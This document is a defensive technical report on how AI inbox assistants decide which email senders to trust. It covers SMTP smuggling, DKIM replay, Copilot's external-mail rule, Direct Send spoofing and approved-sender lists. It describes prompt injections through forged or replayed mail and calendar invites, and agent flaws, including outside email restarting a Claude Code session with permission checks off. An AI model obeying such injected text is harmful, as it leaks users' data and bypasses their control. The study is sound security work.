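SMTP smuggling, which Timo Longin discovered in 2023, exploits the protocol servers use to send each other mail. In this protocol, a fixed sequence of characters marks the end of each message. SEC Consult's *SMTP Smuggling* (2023) explains that some sending servers let slightly different sequences through as ordinary text, and some receiving servers accepted those sequences as the end marker. These receiving servers treated the text after the false marker as a separate message, with a sender the attacker had chosen.

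The smuggled message came from the provider's server, so SPF passed for every domain that had approved that server. An attacker could impersonate about 1.35 million domains through the email services of GMX and Ionos, two related German companies, and millions more through Microsoft's Exchange Online. In each case, the attack worked only against recipients whose servers accepted the false marker.

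A replay attack instead resends a message with a genuine DKIM signature, which stays valid however often the message is delivered. *Replay, Reuse, and Rob* (2025), by the email security vendor Abnormal AI, describes a case from April 2025. Phishers put their text in the name of an application registered with Google, which caused Google to send a signed security alert containing that name. They then had the alert forwarded to victims with its signature intact. Abnormal AI says the message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC early in its delivery, before Microsoft flagged it.

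The email linked to a phishing page on Google Sites, Google's free web hosting service. Apostol (2025) notes in *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack and OAuth Infrastructure Flaw Exploit* that hosting the page there made it look even more like Google's own. According to the news report *Google no reply dkim phishing scam*, attackers had used the same technique on PayPal users a month earlier.

An assistant that trusts Google's domain would trust such an alert even though an attacker wrote its text. The attacker needs a domain that will sign their words, and Millbrook's may never do so. Incomplete signatures make the attack easier because the attacker can add text to an email that is already signed. Chen and colleagues found that American Airlines signed only the From header line, so they could resend one of its emails with a new subject and have Gmail show the original body as an attachment.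 The credit card company Discover signed the body only up to a stated length, which let an attacker add text after that point. In their demonstration, Gmail displayed only the added text.

The fix is mostly up to the signing domain, which should sign the whole body and all the important headers. It can also sign so that adding a second From line invalidates the signature. Of the ten providers in the 2020 tests, only Yahoo used that last protection. DKIM2, if it becomes a standard, would let receiving servers detect replays.

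An assistant could add protection by requiring both SPF and DKIM to pass for the From domain, whereas DMARC requires only one. A smuggled message has no valid signature from the domain it impersonates, and SEC Consult confirms that smuggling fails if the receiver demands more than an SPF match. A replayed message usually arrives from a server that the signing domain has not approved. But much legitimate forwarded mail would also fail the test, as would invoices from Millbrook's billing company. The test therefore seems too strict for deciding which messages to summarise, but it may be acceptable before the assistant makes a payment.

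### Which flaws companies have fixed

The table gives the companies' responses as each report recorded them. Some will have made further changes since.

| Flaw | Source | Fixed | Open or partly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched addresses and altered replays (2020) | Chen and colleagues | Gmail fixed two of the attacks; Zoho changed its servers to mitigate them | iCloud, Tutanota and Thunderbird were working on fixes; Microsoft disregarded the report |
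| Forgery through forwarding (2023) | Liu and colleagues | Gmail, Zoho, Hushmail and Freemail | Microsoft and iCloud fixed part of the problem; Gaggle, a mailing-list service, promised to enforce DMARC; Mail2World remained vulnerable; Runbox did not consider it a flaw |
| SMTP smuggling (2023) | SEC Consult | GMX in August 2023, Microsoft in October 2023 | The makers of Postfix, a widely used mail server, released workarounds; Cisco kept its default setting |
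| Replayed Google alerts (2025) | Apostol | None recorded | Google first declined to act, then agreed to fix the application flaw |

Cisco and SEC Consult disagree about whether Cisco's email gateway, which filters a company's incoming mail, needs fixing. By default, the gateway converts irregular line endings into standard ones, which can turn a false end marker into a real one. Cisco told SEC Consult that this was a feature. SEC Consult counted about 40,000 domains using the cloud version of the product, and found Amazon, PayPal and eBay among the companies whose servers accepted the false marker. SEC Consult switched its own gateway to a setting called "Allow", which leaves the characters unchanged. In its response to the research, Cisco still lists the conversion as the default and describes "Allow" as outdated.

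Smaller suppliers had the problem too. In a January 2024 statement, NetWin acknowledged that its SurgeMail server was vulnerable because it accepted improper line endings. The statement appears in Snoke and Sarvepalli's notice for the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle reports of security flaws.

The people who receive forgeries often cannot fix the cause. Liu and colleagues point out that a badly designed forwarding service mainly endangers users of other services, so its operator has little reason to change it. Attackers can still forge a company's name through someone else's server even if the company has a strict DMARC policy.

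### The minimum for an assistant

An assistant should treat a sender as verified only if the user's own receiving server recorded a DMARC pass for the domain in the address that the assistant will use. If the server recorded any other result, or none, the assistant should treat the sender as unknown. A message still needs a pass even if it reached the inbox or the user made an exception to let a supplier's mail through. The software needs to apply this rule before the model treats the message as coming from a trusted sender or stores anything from it.

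The message must also have exactly one From line with exactly one valid address. If the line is missing, repeated or ambiguous, the assistant should treat the sender as unknown rather than guess the address. Mail.ru told Chen and colleagues that it could not yet block all ambiguous addresses because too many legitimate messages have unusual headers. An assistant can be stricter than a mail server because the message stays in the mailbox and the user loses only the assistant's help with it.

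Finally, ordinary code should extract the address once and use that value to compare with the DMARC result, search the approved-sender list, look up an account and send the reply. No later step should read the address from the original header again. The reply should go only to the verified address, whatever other addresses the message supplies.

These rules would have stopped the forged customer emails, the message with two authors and the address with a hidden comment, but not the state.gov forgery, which arrived with a DMARC pass and a single author. A pass also doesn't identify which person within the domain sent the message. In 2020, Chen and colleagues found that seven of eight providers let an account holder send signed mail that could appear to come from another user. De Ceukelaire got a victim's automatic out-of-office reply to carry a command to an agent. A customer-service agent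 that can reveal account data or move money should therefore require the customer to sign in outside email first.

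## Internal and external senders

The simplest sender gate checks whether a message comes from inside the organisation. It treats a sender as internal if their domain is on the organisation's list of its own domains, and as external otherwise. Software can apply this test to a whole mailbox because it needs only the sender's address and that short list. But the test classifies addresses, and people usually mean something else by "outsider".

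### Four awkward senders

Suppose that Dana's customer, the company that owns buyer.example, has only that domain on its list.

Last year the company bought a printing firm, whose staff still use their old domain and a separate mail system. The test classifies them as external even though they are now colleagues.

The IT department gave a contractor a buyer.example account for a three-month job, so the contractor counts as internal, even if they also work for a competitor.

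Dividing senders into internal and external puts someone who has supplied the company for ten years in the same group as a stranger who registered a domain this morning.

A marketing agency sends the company's own newsletter from outside servers. The header From address uses the company's domain (news@buyer.example), but the envelope sender may use the agency's. In that case, software will classify the newsletter as internal if it reads the header but external if it reads the envelope.

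Only the newsletter poses a technical problem. In the other three cases, the software correctly identifies the sender as internal or external, but that is a poor guide to whom the company trusts. Classifying a colleague as external makes the assistant less useful, while classifying an untrustworthy person as internal lets that person's text reach the model with no further check.

### Microsoft's rule for Copilot

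Microsoft uses this definition in Purview, its set of tools for data protection and compliance, to restrict what Copilot reads. *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), a Microsoft notice to administrators, describes the restriction as a new option in data loss prevention (DLP). Companies mostly use DLP to stop confidential information from getting out, but this option keeps outside text away from Copilot.

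An administrator creates a DLP policy that prevents Copilot from processing email from external users. Microsoft's software then compares each sender's domain with the tenant's accepted domains. A tenant is one organisation's separate area within Microsoft's cloud, and its accepted domains are those the organisation has set up there for its own mail.

If the sender's domain is not one of the allowed domains, Copilot cannot refer to the email, summarise it or use it to ground an answer. Microsoft says in its documentation that Copilot will not cite the email either. This is stricter than the DLP rule for confidential items, which stops Copilot from using an item's content but may still let it cite the item.

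Copilot still uses internal mail and files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, and tells the user that a company policy excluded some content. According to a roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026), the rule also covers agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio and publishes to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The rule is off by default, so Copilot continues to read outside mail unless an administrator sets up the rule. It is still a preview, which Microsoft began releasing in June 2026. Microsoft first planned to start the general release in late July 2026, but by 17 July had moved it to January 2027. On 6 November, it postponed the release again, to June 2027.

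Microsoft had planned a similar control earlier. *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* (Ferreira, 2025) reposts a Microsoft roadmap entry from April 2025 for a control over which emails Copilot could summarise. (XPIA is Microsoft's abbreviation for prompt injection through outside material.) Microsoft promised "deterministic protection" against attacks from unfamiliar domains, meaning a fixed rule rather than a classifier's judgement. It planned to release the control in June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public. The present rule is similar but has a different roadmap number, and its general release is currently scheduled for two years after the earlier control's planned release.

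### Redmond's test and objections

Tony Redmond of Office 365 for IT Pros tested the preview with a message from Google about Google Payments. With the rule on, Copilot could not find the message, although it was still in the inbox.

Redmond was surprised that the rule also applies to mail received before the administrator turned it on. An employee who asks Copilot about the Millbrook contract before and after the change may get a worse answer the second time. That will confuse people, but a rule that covered only new mail would be much weaker, because a hostile message may already be in the mailbox. The EchoLeak email caused harm when a later search retrieved it.

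The main objection concerns accepted domains. Microsoft lets up to five tenants join in a "multi-tenant organisation", which is meant to establish trust between them, but Redmond points out that the rule still counts mail from the other tenants as external. Dana's customer and its printing firm could join one, and Copilot would still ignore the printing firm's mail. Redmond also expects complaints from companies that get valuable information from trusted partners. Microsoft's documentation describes no way to exempt a partner's domain.

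To limit the loss, Redmond suggests applying the rule only to some accounts, such as those of executives. Attackers are likely to target executives, and because Copilot can open whatever its user can, a successful attack could expose a great deal. Redmond would select the accounts with an administrative unit, a named group of accounts. According to Microsoft's documentation, DLP policies for Copilot do not support administrative units. But in Asböck's walk-through of the set-up, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, the administrator defines which users the policy includes. Covering only executives therefore seems possible, though perhaps not with an administrative unit.

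This arrangement still offers only partial protection, because a payroll clerk's Copilot, which can open salary records, would continue to read email from strangers.

### No sign of an authentication check

Microsoft says the rule checks "email metadata only", specifically the sender's domain. The documentation does not mention SPF, DKIM or DMARC, or specify whether the domain comes from the header From address or the envelope sender. Asböck likewise describes only a comparison with accepted domains.

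If that is all the rule does, a message that forges buyer.example in the field the rule checks counts as internal. The rule would then depend on the mail system to catch the forgery first. Redmond's test used a message from an outside domain, so it doesn't show how the rule treats a forged internal address. An administrator could check by sending a harmless message from an outside server with the company's own domain in the From line and asking Copilot about it, then repeating the test with the company's domain in the envelope sender address.

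### Google's nearest equivalent

Google describes no comparable rule for Gemini, its assistant in Gmail and Google's office programs. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* describes a setting that lets administrators switch Gmail on or off as a source that Gemini searches, for everyone or for chosen departments and groups. Switching it off excludes mail from colleagues as well as strangers. Users may also lose AI Overviews in Gmail search and AI Inbox.

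Even then, Gemini can use an email that the user refers to or has open, so someone who opens a stranger's message and asks for a summary would still give its text to the model. Google says an organisation's DLP rules also control access to data sources, but it describes no rule that depends on the sender.

### Outside mail that appears internal

A company should be good at spotting email that forges its own domain, because it controls both the domain's DNS records and the server that receives the mail. Microsoft's recent accounts of Exchange Online, its hosted email service, show how this detection can fail.

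One weak point is Direct Send, a feature of Microsoft's Exchange Online. Microsoft's *Introducing more control over Direct Send in Exchange Online* (2025) explains that it lets devices and outside services send mail from a company's own domain to the company's own mailboxes without authenticating. A scanner that emails documents to staff, for example, may have no way to log in to a mail account. Apart from the domain, these messages look to Exchange Online like any anonymous mail from the internet, and an attacker can send the same kind of message.

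SPF, DKIM and DMARC are supposed to distinguish the scanner's mail from the attacker's. For companies that don't need Direct Send, Microsoft has added a setting that rejects anonymous mail from their accepted domains. The setting is off by default, but Microsoft plans to turn it on permanently for new tenants.

The setting checks only the envelope sender, so DMARC has to catch messages that forge the company's domain only in the From line.

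Companies that filter mail before it reaches Exchange Online have another problem. Suppose Dana's customer pays a security firm to do this filtering. The customer's MX record, the DNS entry that names the server for incoming mail, points to the filter. But the customer still has its own public delivery address at Microsoft, and Microsoft acknowledges in *Direct Send vs sending directly to an Exchange Online tenant* (2025) that anyone can guess it. Exchange Online accepts mail sent to that address by default, so an attacker can skip the filter. To prevent this, the administrator has to set up a connector, a defined route for incoming mail, and reject everything that does not come from the filter's servers.

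The filter can also interfere with Microsoft's own checks. If the administrator has not configured the connector properly, Exchange Online can't reliably tell whether a message is forged. Microsoft's *Phishing actors exploit complex routing and misconfigurations to spoof domains* (2026) reports that attackers have exploited such set-ups more often since May 2025. They send fake password notices, fake voicemails and fake HR messages, often with the recipient's own address in both the "To" and "From" lines.

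In one of Microsoft's examples, the message failed SPF and DMARC and had no DKIM signature, but the receiving system took no action because of the tenant's complex routing. In another, the accounting department received a bill for $9,860, apparently from its own address and under the chief executive's name. Below the bill was an invented earlier exchange between the chief executive and the person asking for payment. An assistant told only that the sender was internal would have no reason to question the message, though a human reader might wonder why the department was writing to itself.

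Microsoft says it detects most of these attempts and that tenants whose MX records point directly to its service are not vulnerable to them. Its advice on prevention has been inconsistent. In the 2025 post on Direct Send, it recommended publishing an SPF record that gives unlisted servers a "softfail", because legitimate mail sometimes takes an unlisted route. In January 2026, it told companies with complex routing to use a hard "fail" and a DMARC policy of "reject".

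Others put more of the blame on Direct Send. Cisco Talos' *Reducing abuse of Microsoft 365 Exchange Online's Direct Send* reports a rise in phishing through the feature and says it attracts attackers because it can bypass standard checks. Google Cloud Community's *Mind the gap* cites the security company Varonis, which counted more than 70 organisations targeted since May 2025. Microsoft attributes the attacks in its January post to routing and weak policies, and denies that they exploit a vulnerability in Direct Send. Either way, an inbox assistant has the same problem, because an outsider's text arrives under an insider's address.

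### A better test for internal mail

Exchange already records enough information to identify many of these messages. In the forgeries that Microsoft describes, one header field marks the sender as belonging to the organisation, but another gives the message's direction as "Incoming", and the AuthAs field has the value "Anonymous", which means the message came from an external source.

A sender gate could therefore count a message as internal only if the sender's domain is on the company's list and the company's own mail system recorded the sender as internal when it accepted the message. The second check would also help with mail between colleagues, which may have no DMARC result. Microsoft uses the same field in an example quarantine rule to let internal mail through. As with authentication results, the gate must read the value its own server wrote, not one the sender supplied.

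The stricter test would exclude some harmless mail. Microsoft cautions that an incoming message with an internal-looking sender is not necessarily malicious, and mail from the scanner and the newsletter would probably fit that description. The company could accept the newsletter if it passes DMARC for buyer.example, or leave it out, since an assistant can manage without it.

The test does nothing about the contractor, who logs in to a real account and is internal by every technical measure.

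### Labels for human readers

Long before they had AI assistants to protect, organisations marked outside mail for their employees. The methods differ mainly in where the mark appears.

- **Outlook's tag.** An administrator turns it on with a command, and Exchange then stores a property on each message from an external sender, which Outlook displays as the word "External". Tenable's *Ensure email from external senders is identified*, which reproduces a widely used security checklist, recommends this method and notes that it does not tag mail already in the inbox. Users can also sort their mail by the tag, as Microsoft's *External email tag now supported in Inbox Rules* explains.
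- **Subject prefixes.** A rule on the mail server adds "[EXTERNAL]" to the subject line. This works in any mail program.
- **Banners.** A similar rule inserts a warning at the top of the message body. The sender's own code may be able to hide it, as a researcher demonstrated in Sjouwerman (2021), in *Phishing Scammers Remove ‘External Sender’ Email Warnings Impersonating Internal Users*.

Google Workspace also includes such marks or can add them, according to Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*. Their trial at a large German university hospital is the most informative test of whether the marks work. They randomly divided 7,044 email accounts into 12 groups and sent everyone a fake offer of a hospital cafeteria voucher. In the one group whose email had no mark, 16.5% tried to log in on the fake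 website. The table shows how far other groups fell below that rate.

| What the staff saw | Reduction in login attempts |
|---|---|
| "[EXTERNAL]" in the subject line | 17% (not statistically significant) |
| "[EXTERNAL]" in the From line | 24% (not statistically significant) |
| External banner in the message body | 53% |
| All three external marks together | 58% |
| Explicit phishing warning, in three designs | 80%, 83% and 94% |
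| Delivery to the spam folder | 90% |

The comparison makes explicit warnings look more effective than they would be in ordinary use, because the hospital put one on every phishing email in those groups, whereas a filter would first have to recognise the email as suspicious. An external mark doesn't depend on that recognition, but it also appears on a lot of harmless mail. Each person in the trial received a single test email, so the results don't show how people respond after seeing many marked messages. Tolsdorf and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit for this reason.

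Other studies also suggest that warnings shown only on suspicious mail reduce clicks. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), people who saw no warnings clicked on simulated phishing links 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw short warnings and 1,289 for those who saw detailed ones. In a smaller experiment in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), 48.9% of the people who opened a phishing email clicked when there was no security cue, and 37.2% clicked when there was one. That difference could be chance, because the two groups had only 94 and 86 people.

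The evidence on general external marks is mixed. In *External email tags in phishing detection*, Laava (2024) tested Outlook's built-in tag on two randomly chosen groups and found no significant difference in how they handled phishing messages. But in *Success Outcomes of Using External Sender Email Disclaimers*, Coller (2020) reported 41% fewer clicks on targeted test emails after the University of Saskatchewan introduced external warnings. Coller, the university's security chief, could compare staff with and without the warnings because the roll-out was gradual.

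The form of the mark may explain part of the disagreement. Saskatchewan used full sentences to warn readers not to click links unless they recognised the sender, and a banner also worked better than a bare tag in the hospital. Laava suspects, as do Tolsdorf and colleagues, that staff need to learn what a tag means before it can help. Coller had no long-term data, so the 41% may not have lasted.

It is also unclear how much people care whether a message is internal. Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) describes a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies, in which phishing emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation fooled more people. In an earlier round of the hospital trial, however, an internal domain in the sender's address made no difference. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that employees tend to ignore the part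 of an address after the @ sign. If so, people may respond to a message that sounds internal without checking its domain, which a software gate would check every time.

External-sender banners lose their meaning if nearly every message has one. ISACA's *Being Warned* describes an organisation that dealt mostly with outsiders, where roughly 95% of emails had the banner and staff groaned when someone mentioned it. An assistant that read only internal mail would be of little use to that organisation.

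Employees also push back against the definition of an external sender. Fowler (2020) reported in *Email Banner* that after the University of Missouri introduced a banner, staff received so many requests to exempt business partners that they were in "exception request hell". The partners were clearly external, but the people who worked with them did not consider them a danger.

Outlook's tag allows such exemptions, and in Office 365 IT Pros (2021) Redmond set it to skip mail from quest.com and microsoft.com. Outlook checks the exemption list against the header From address, according to Microsoft's *Set-ExternalInOutlook*, so a message that forges an exempted partner's address might also go untagged.

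## Known contacts and approved-sender lists

A sender gate can let in long-standing suppliers such as Dana by admitting known contacts, meaning people the user has saved, approved or corresponded with. The definition of a known contact varies by product, and under some definitions a stranger can qualify with a single email.

### Google Calendar's known senders

Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced a setting that automatically adds an invitation to the user's calendar only if it comes from a known sender. A known sender is someone at the user's company domain, in the user's contacts, or with whom the user has interacted before. Other invitations still arrive by email and appear on the calendar once the user accepts them.

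Google built the setting to reduce spam, but invitations can also carry prompt injections. *Prompt Injection Defense*, a guide to securing a personal AI agent, describes, for example, an invitation whose title contains an instruction to forward all the user's email.

Google does not define what counts as interacting with a sender, but its current help page, *Manage invitations in Calendar*, links known-sender status to automatic contact saving. If a sender still appears as unknown after an interaction, Google advises users to check that their account lets Google products save people's contact information when they interact. To make a sender unknown again, users have to delete them from a list named "Other contacts", which many people have probably never opened.

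A user can therefore make someone a known sender without deciding to trust them. Suppose a stranger asks Dana's customer whether it buys recycled paper, and an employee answers "No, sorry." If that reply counts as an interaction, the stranger is now a known sender. Google also warns that the setting might reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, so an attacker may be able to find out whether they have become a known sender.

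A loose definition of "known contact" does little harm on a calendar, where the usual result is an unwanted event, but it is much riskier for an assistant that can open files or send mail.

### What it takes to become known

| Definition of "known" | What a stranger needs to do |
|---|---|
| Saved in the address book | Persuade the user to save the address, or draw a reply if the mail program saves contacts automatically |
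| Written to before | Draw one reply |
| Received from before | Send one harmless message |
| Approved by hand | Send a first message that looks worth accepting |
| On a listed domain | Get an account at that domain |

The weakest test is whether the sender has written before, because a stranger can pass it without the user doing anything. The security company Sophos uses this test in its email filter, which treats a sender as new if they have not written to that mailbox in the past six months. This is reasonable for picking out messages that deserve a closer look. If the same test decided which messages an assistant could read and act on, an attacker could pass it by sending a harmless email the day before the prompt injection. It would also exclude a supplier who sends one invoice a year.

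Requiring the user to have written to the sender is somewhat better, but many people answer strangers as part of their job, and an automatic reply might also count as writing to the sender. The sample code in *Trusted Senders*, by Xobni, a company that provides mailboxes for AI agents, replies to every unlisted sender that the agent accepts instructions only from authorised people. If the gate admitted anyone the agent had written to, unlisted senders would be admitted once they had been sent this reply.

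AgentMail, another provider of agent mailboxes, has a related exception. Its *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?* explains that replies to the agent's own messages skip the approved-sender list for new mail, and that the agent receives all of them by default. An agent that books restaurant tables needs this, because the restaurant will reply from an address that nobody has listed. But AgentMail recognises a reply by a header line that identifies the earlier message, and the sender's software writes that line. The documentation doesn't mention any check that the reply comes from the address the agent wrote to. Developers can restrict replies with a separate list, but they would then have to add each restaurant before it replies.

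A stricter rule would count only conversations that the user started. A stranger could no longer qualify by sending a question, but an attacker could still set up a website for a fake supplier and wait for the user to enquire.

Contacts that the user saved deliberately are better evidence that a sender can be trusted than contacts the software saved automatically, provided the software can tell the two apart. Approving a whole domain offers little protection if it belongs to a public email provider, where anyone can open an account. It offers more if the domain belongs to an organization such as Millbrook, where an attacker would have to be hired or break in to get an account.

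### Approval by hand

*The Screener*, from the email service HEY, describes a queue of first-time senders in which the user answers Yes or No to each. HEY does not tell senders when the user rejects them. The user can also approve a whole domain. Contacts the user has added or imported skip the queue, as does anyone who puts a code from the user in the subject line.

Outlook has a similar feature for personal accounts. According to Microsoft's *Sender Screening*, the user's choices also appear in Outlook's lists of safe and blocked senders, so an approval may do more than the user intended. Microsoft's advice on business mailboxes, *Create safe sender lists in EOP*, warns that mail from safe senders bypasses parts of the spam filter, which makes it much easier for attackers to reach the inbox.

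An attacker can get past this type of screen by sending a plausible first message to a user who does not look closely. This may not be hard, because few people would research every sender in a long queue. A screenshot on HEY's help page shows 165 first-time senders waiting for a decision.

Users may also approve a sender without deciding whether an assistant should follow that sender's instructions. In HEY, users choose whom they want to hear from. Approving a newsletter is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the publisher should be able to direct an assistant with access to the company's files. If a sender gate reuses these approvals, it should treat them only as permission to read the sender's mail.

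Pairing is a more demanding form of approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can receive messages through chat services such as Telegram and Discord. A new sender messages the agent's chat account and receives a code, which the user approves in their Claude Code session. Anthropic says the software then adds the sender's ID to the approved list and silently drops messages from everyone not on it. This works well when a few people instruct an agent, but a company could hardly ask each new customer to do it.

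### A listed address and a DMARC pass

The software must verify that a message really came from an approved address, however that address got onto the list. Several published designs therefore require both that the message pass DMARC and that its address be on the list. Neither check is enough alone, because a stranger can pass DMARC with their own domain and a forger can copy a listed address.

ZeptoClaw, an AI agent program that can take instructions by email, relied on the list alone. GitHub's *ZeptoClaw* (2026), a security advisory from March, explains that versions up to 0.7.5 compared the From address with the list but never checked the authentication results, relying on the mail provider to catch forgeries. Version 0.7.6 fixes this. The advisory recommends checking authentication before consulting the list, listing whole addresses and refusing everyone else by default.

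Keeping the list secret would not have helped much. In an older post on spam filtering, Microsoft points out that attackers can easily guess that a company has approved its chief executive, its suppliers and perhaps its own domain. Microsoft advises treating a sender as safe only if the message passes DMARC and comes from the right domain. Sophos always enforces authentication for addresses that users approve, and recommends that administrators turn it on for the addresses they approve.

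Hermes, a personal agent from the AI company Nous Research, has a particularly thorough version. According to Nous Research's *Email Setup*, it makes these checks before acting on a message:

1. It reads only the topmost Authentication-Results line, where the receiving server puts its own record.
2. The server identifier in that line must exactly match the one the owner has configured. If the owner has configured none, Hermes trusts no results and drops the mail.
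3. The line must show a DMARC pass, or an SPF or DKIM pass for a domain that matches the From address. This lets in properly authenticated mail from domains without a DMARC record.
4. The whole From address must be on the list, unless the owner has approved the sender through pairing or opened the agent to everyone.

Hermes requires authentication even when anyone may write to it. It keeps a separate conversation for each From address and replies to that address. A forged message would put the attacker's text into another person's conversation and cause Hermes to email that person.

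If a forwarding service breaks the authentication of a listed person's message, Hermes drops the message and logs a warning. Owners whose mail server does not record authentication results can switch the check off, but Hermes then accepts whatever address the From line contains.

### What happens to unlisted mail

Agent products differ in how they treat senders who are not on the approved list, and in whether they verify the identity of listed senders.

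| Product | Unlisted mail | Sender authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Ignored by default; the owner can choose to send a pairing code, or one refusal a day | Required unless the owner turns it off |
| AgentMail | Stored with the label "blocked" and hidden from the agent | Checked, but more loosely than a DMARC pass |
| Resend's short example | Acknowledged to the mail service, never passed to the agent | Not checked |
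| Xobni | Delivered, with a field marking the sender as untrusted | None described |
| Nylas | Delivered unless a rule blocks it | Rules for incoming mail look only at the sender's address or domain |

AgentMail's two features do not fully implement the two-condition design. AgentMail's *Why are my emails not showing up?* says the service drops mail that fails DMARC if the domain's policy is "quarantine" or "reject". It labels some other mail "unauthenticated", but not if SPF, DKIM or DMARC passes, even if the SPF pass is for an unrelated envelope domain. If Millbrook had no DMARC record, a forger could use Dana's address in the From line, pass SPF with a different domain and avoid the label. Since September 2026, AgentMail has provided a separate field that excludes such unrelated passes. Developers who want both conditions should check that field.

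Resend, which provides email services to developers, recommends a strict list of addresses as the starting point for most agents. The short example in Resend's *Agent Email Inbox Skill* verifies a signature before checking the list, but the signature only proves that the notification came from Resend, not who wrote the email. The full package also includes guidance on forged senders.

With Xobni, the agent receives the text of every message, and the developer's code has to act on the trust field. The agent can also use a tool to add people to the list. An agent should not be able to edit the list that protects it, because a stranger could send a message that persuades the model to add them. All of the stranger's earlier mail would then be trusted too, since Xobni works out the field each time the agent retrieves a message.

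Developers also should not ask the model to check senders. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Varonis tested an agent that had been told to verify senders. Someone using an outside Gmail address posed as a team leader dealing with an emergency, and the agent sent mock passwords and access keys to that address.

Small differences in default settings can matter as much as the list itself. According to ZeroClaw's *Email*, the documentation for another agent program, an empty list admits nobody. According to *List sender filters for an inbox*, from the communications company Telnyx, the company's mailboxes admit everyone when both lists are empty. Nylas blocks a message if a technical fault prevents it from evaluating a blocking rule, which is the safe choice. But if someone deletes a list, the rules that refer to it stop matching, so senders who were blocked by such a rule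 can get through.

A list also protects only the parts of the software that check it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57495* (2026) describes a flaw in AgenticMail, which gives AI agents email addresses and phone numbers. One part of the program checked that a reply came from the agent's operator, but a more powerful part did not. Any outside email that reached a certain mailbox could therefore restart the operator's Claude Code session with its permission checks turned off. AgenticMail fixed the flaw in July 2026 with version 0.9.43 of its core package and new versions of three related packages.

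Hermes is designed to receive email by two routes. Its approved-sender list belongs to the part that lets people talk to the agent by email. Nous Research's *Give Your Agent Its Own Email Address* describes a separate tool that the agent uses to search and read a mailbox as part of its work, for example to summarise newsletters. The approved-sender list may not cover what the agent reads through that tool.

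Most of these products give the agent an address of its own, and Nous Research tells owners not to connect a personal mailbox. Ignoring strangers is easy at a separate address because few of them have any reason to write to it. It is harder in a person's everyday mailbox. Receiptor AI, which works with a user's existing inboxes, can be set for each inbox to analyse only mail from approved senders or everything except mail from blocked senders. It recommends the first mode for people who get a lot of non-business mail and want it to process only a known set of vendors. An approved-sender list suits a narrow task like this much better than a request to summarise the morning's email.

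### What a list entry identifies

An approved-sender list can admit the wrong person if its entries are ambiguous, even if it covers every route. OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own machines, had a series of such flaws in 2026. They affected chat services, where each account has a permanent ID and a display name that its owner can change. A display name is easier to type into a settings file, but another user can take the same one.

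OSV's *CVE-2026-53823* (2026), from a database of software flaws, describes how a Slack user could change their display name to match an entry on the list and gain access intended for someone else. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) record the same flaw on Discord and on Matrix, a chat network that runs across many independent servers. An earlier Matrix flaw, in OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026), also let an entry match the first part of a username regardless of the account's server. On Google Chat, according to GitLab's *GHSA-chm2-m3w2-wcxm* (2026), an entry could match an account's email address as well as its permanent ID.

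| Service | Advisory | What an entry could match | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | CVE-2026-53823 | Display name | Before 2026.5.3 | 2026.5.3 |
| Discord | CVE-2026-53849 | Display name | Before 2026.5.7 | 2026.5.7 |
| Matrix | CVE-2026-53811 | Display name | Before 2026.5.7 | 2026.5.7 |
| Matrix | CVE-2026-28471 | Display name, or username without its server | From 2026.1.14-1 until 2026.2.2 | 2026.2.2 |
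| Google Chat | GHSA-chm2-m3w2-wcxm | Email address | Up to 2026.1.24-3 of the older clawdbot package | None under the old name; the advisory links to OpenClaw 2026.2.14 |

GitLab rates the Google Chat flaw 3.3 out of 10, while OSV rates the Slack and Discord flaws 8.6. The Google Chat score is probably lower because changing an account's email address is usually harder than editing a profile.

OpenClaw had tried to solve the problem before the flaws of May and June came to light. Its documentation for version 2026.2.23 says that it compares incoming Slack messages by ID by default, and that matching directly by name requires a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". But when the agent started, it still looked up the names on the list to find their IDs. The Hacker News traces five flaws to this step, in the extensions for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. If an attacker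 had the right display name when the agent started, the software could put the attacker's permanent ID on the list. The attacker's later messages would then match by ID and be let in.

Another Discord flaw came from simplifying names before comparing them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026) explains that two different names could become the same text and match one entry. In version 2026.2.22, OpenClaw began preferring IDs where it could find them. It kept entries that use names for compatibility, but its security audit now warns about them. Hermes had a related problem with the messaging service SimpleX. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-17432* describes how owners put display names on a list where the software expected numeric IDs.

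Each entry on an approved-sender list also needs a clear scope. GitLab lists an OpenClaw flaw in which approving someone for direct messages on iMessage could also authorise them in group chats. Anthropic warns developers against the opposite mistake, approving a chat room and so admitting everyone in it.

### From chat accounts to email addresses

An email gate, like one on Slack, should not match on display names. Matching "dana" without "@millbrook.example" would repeat the earlier Matrix flaw, and Hermes specifically rules this out. Approving a mailing list is the email equivalent of approving a chat room.

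The OpenClaw remedy, however, was to use permanent account IDs, and email has none. The best available identifier is the full address, which the Google Chat advisory describes as too changeable. Millbrook could give Dana's old address to her successor. If the company let its domain registration lapse, a new owner could set up DMARC and send mail from dana@millbrook.example that met both conditions. The assistant could reduce this risk by removing addresses from the list after some months without mail and asking the user to approve them again.

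The start-up flaw can also occur in email. Suppose the user tells an assistant to accept mail from Dana, and the software searches the address book for that name. If the mail program has automatically saved a stranger who writes as "Dana, Millbrook", the software may put the stranger's address on the approved-sender list. The stranger's later messages would then pass authentication and come from a listed address. The software should show the user the full address and ask for confirmation before adding it to the list.

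## Verified messages that still carry an attack

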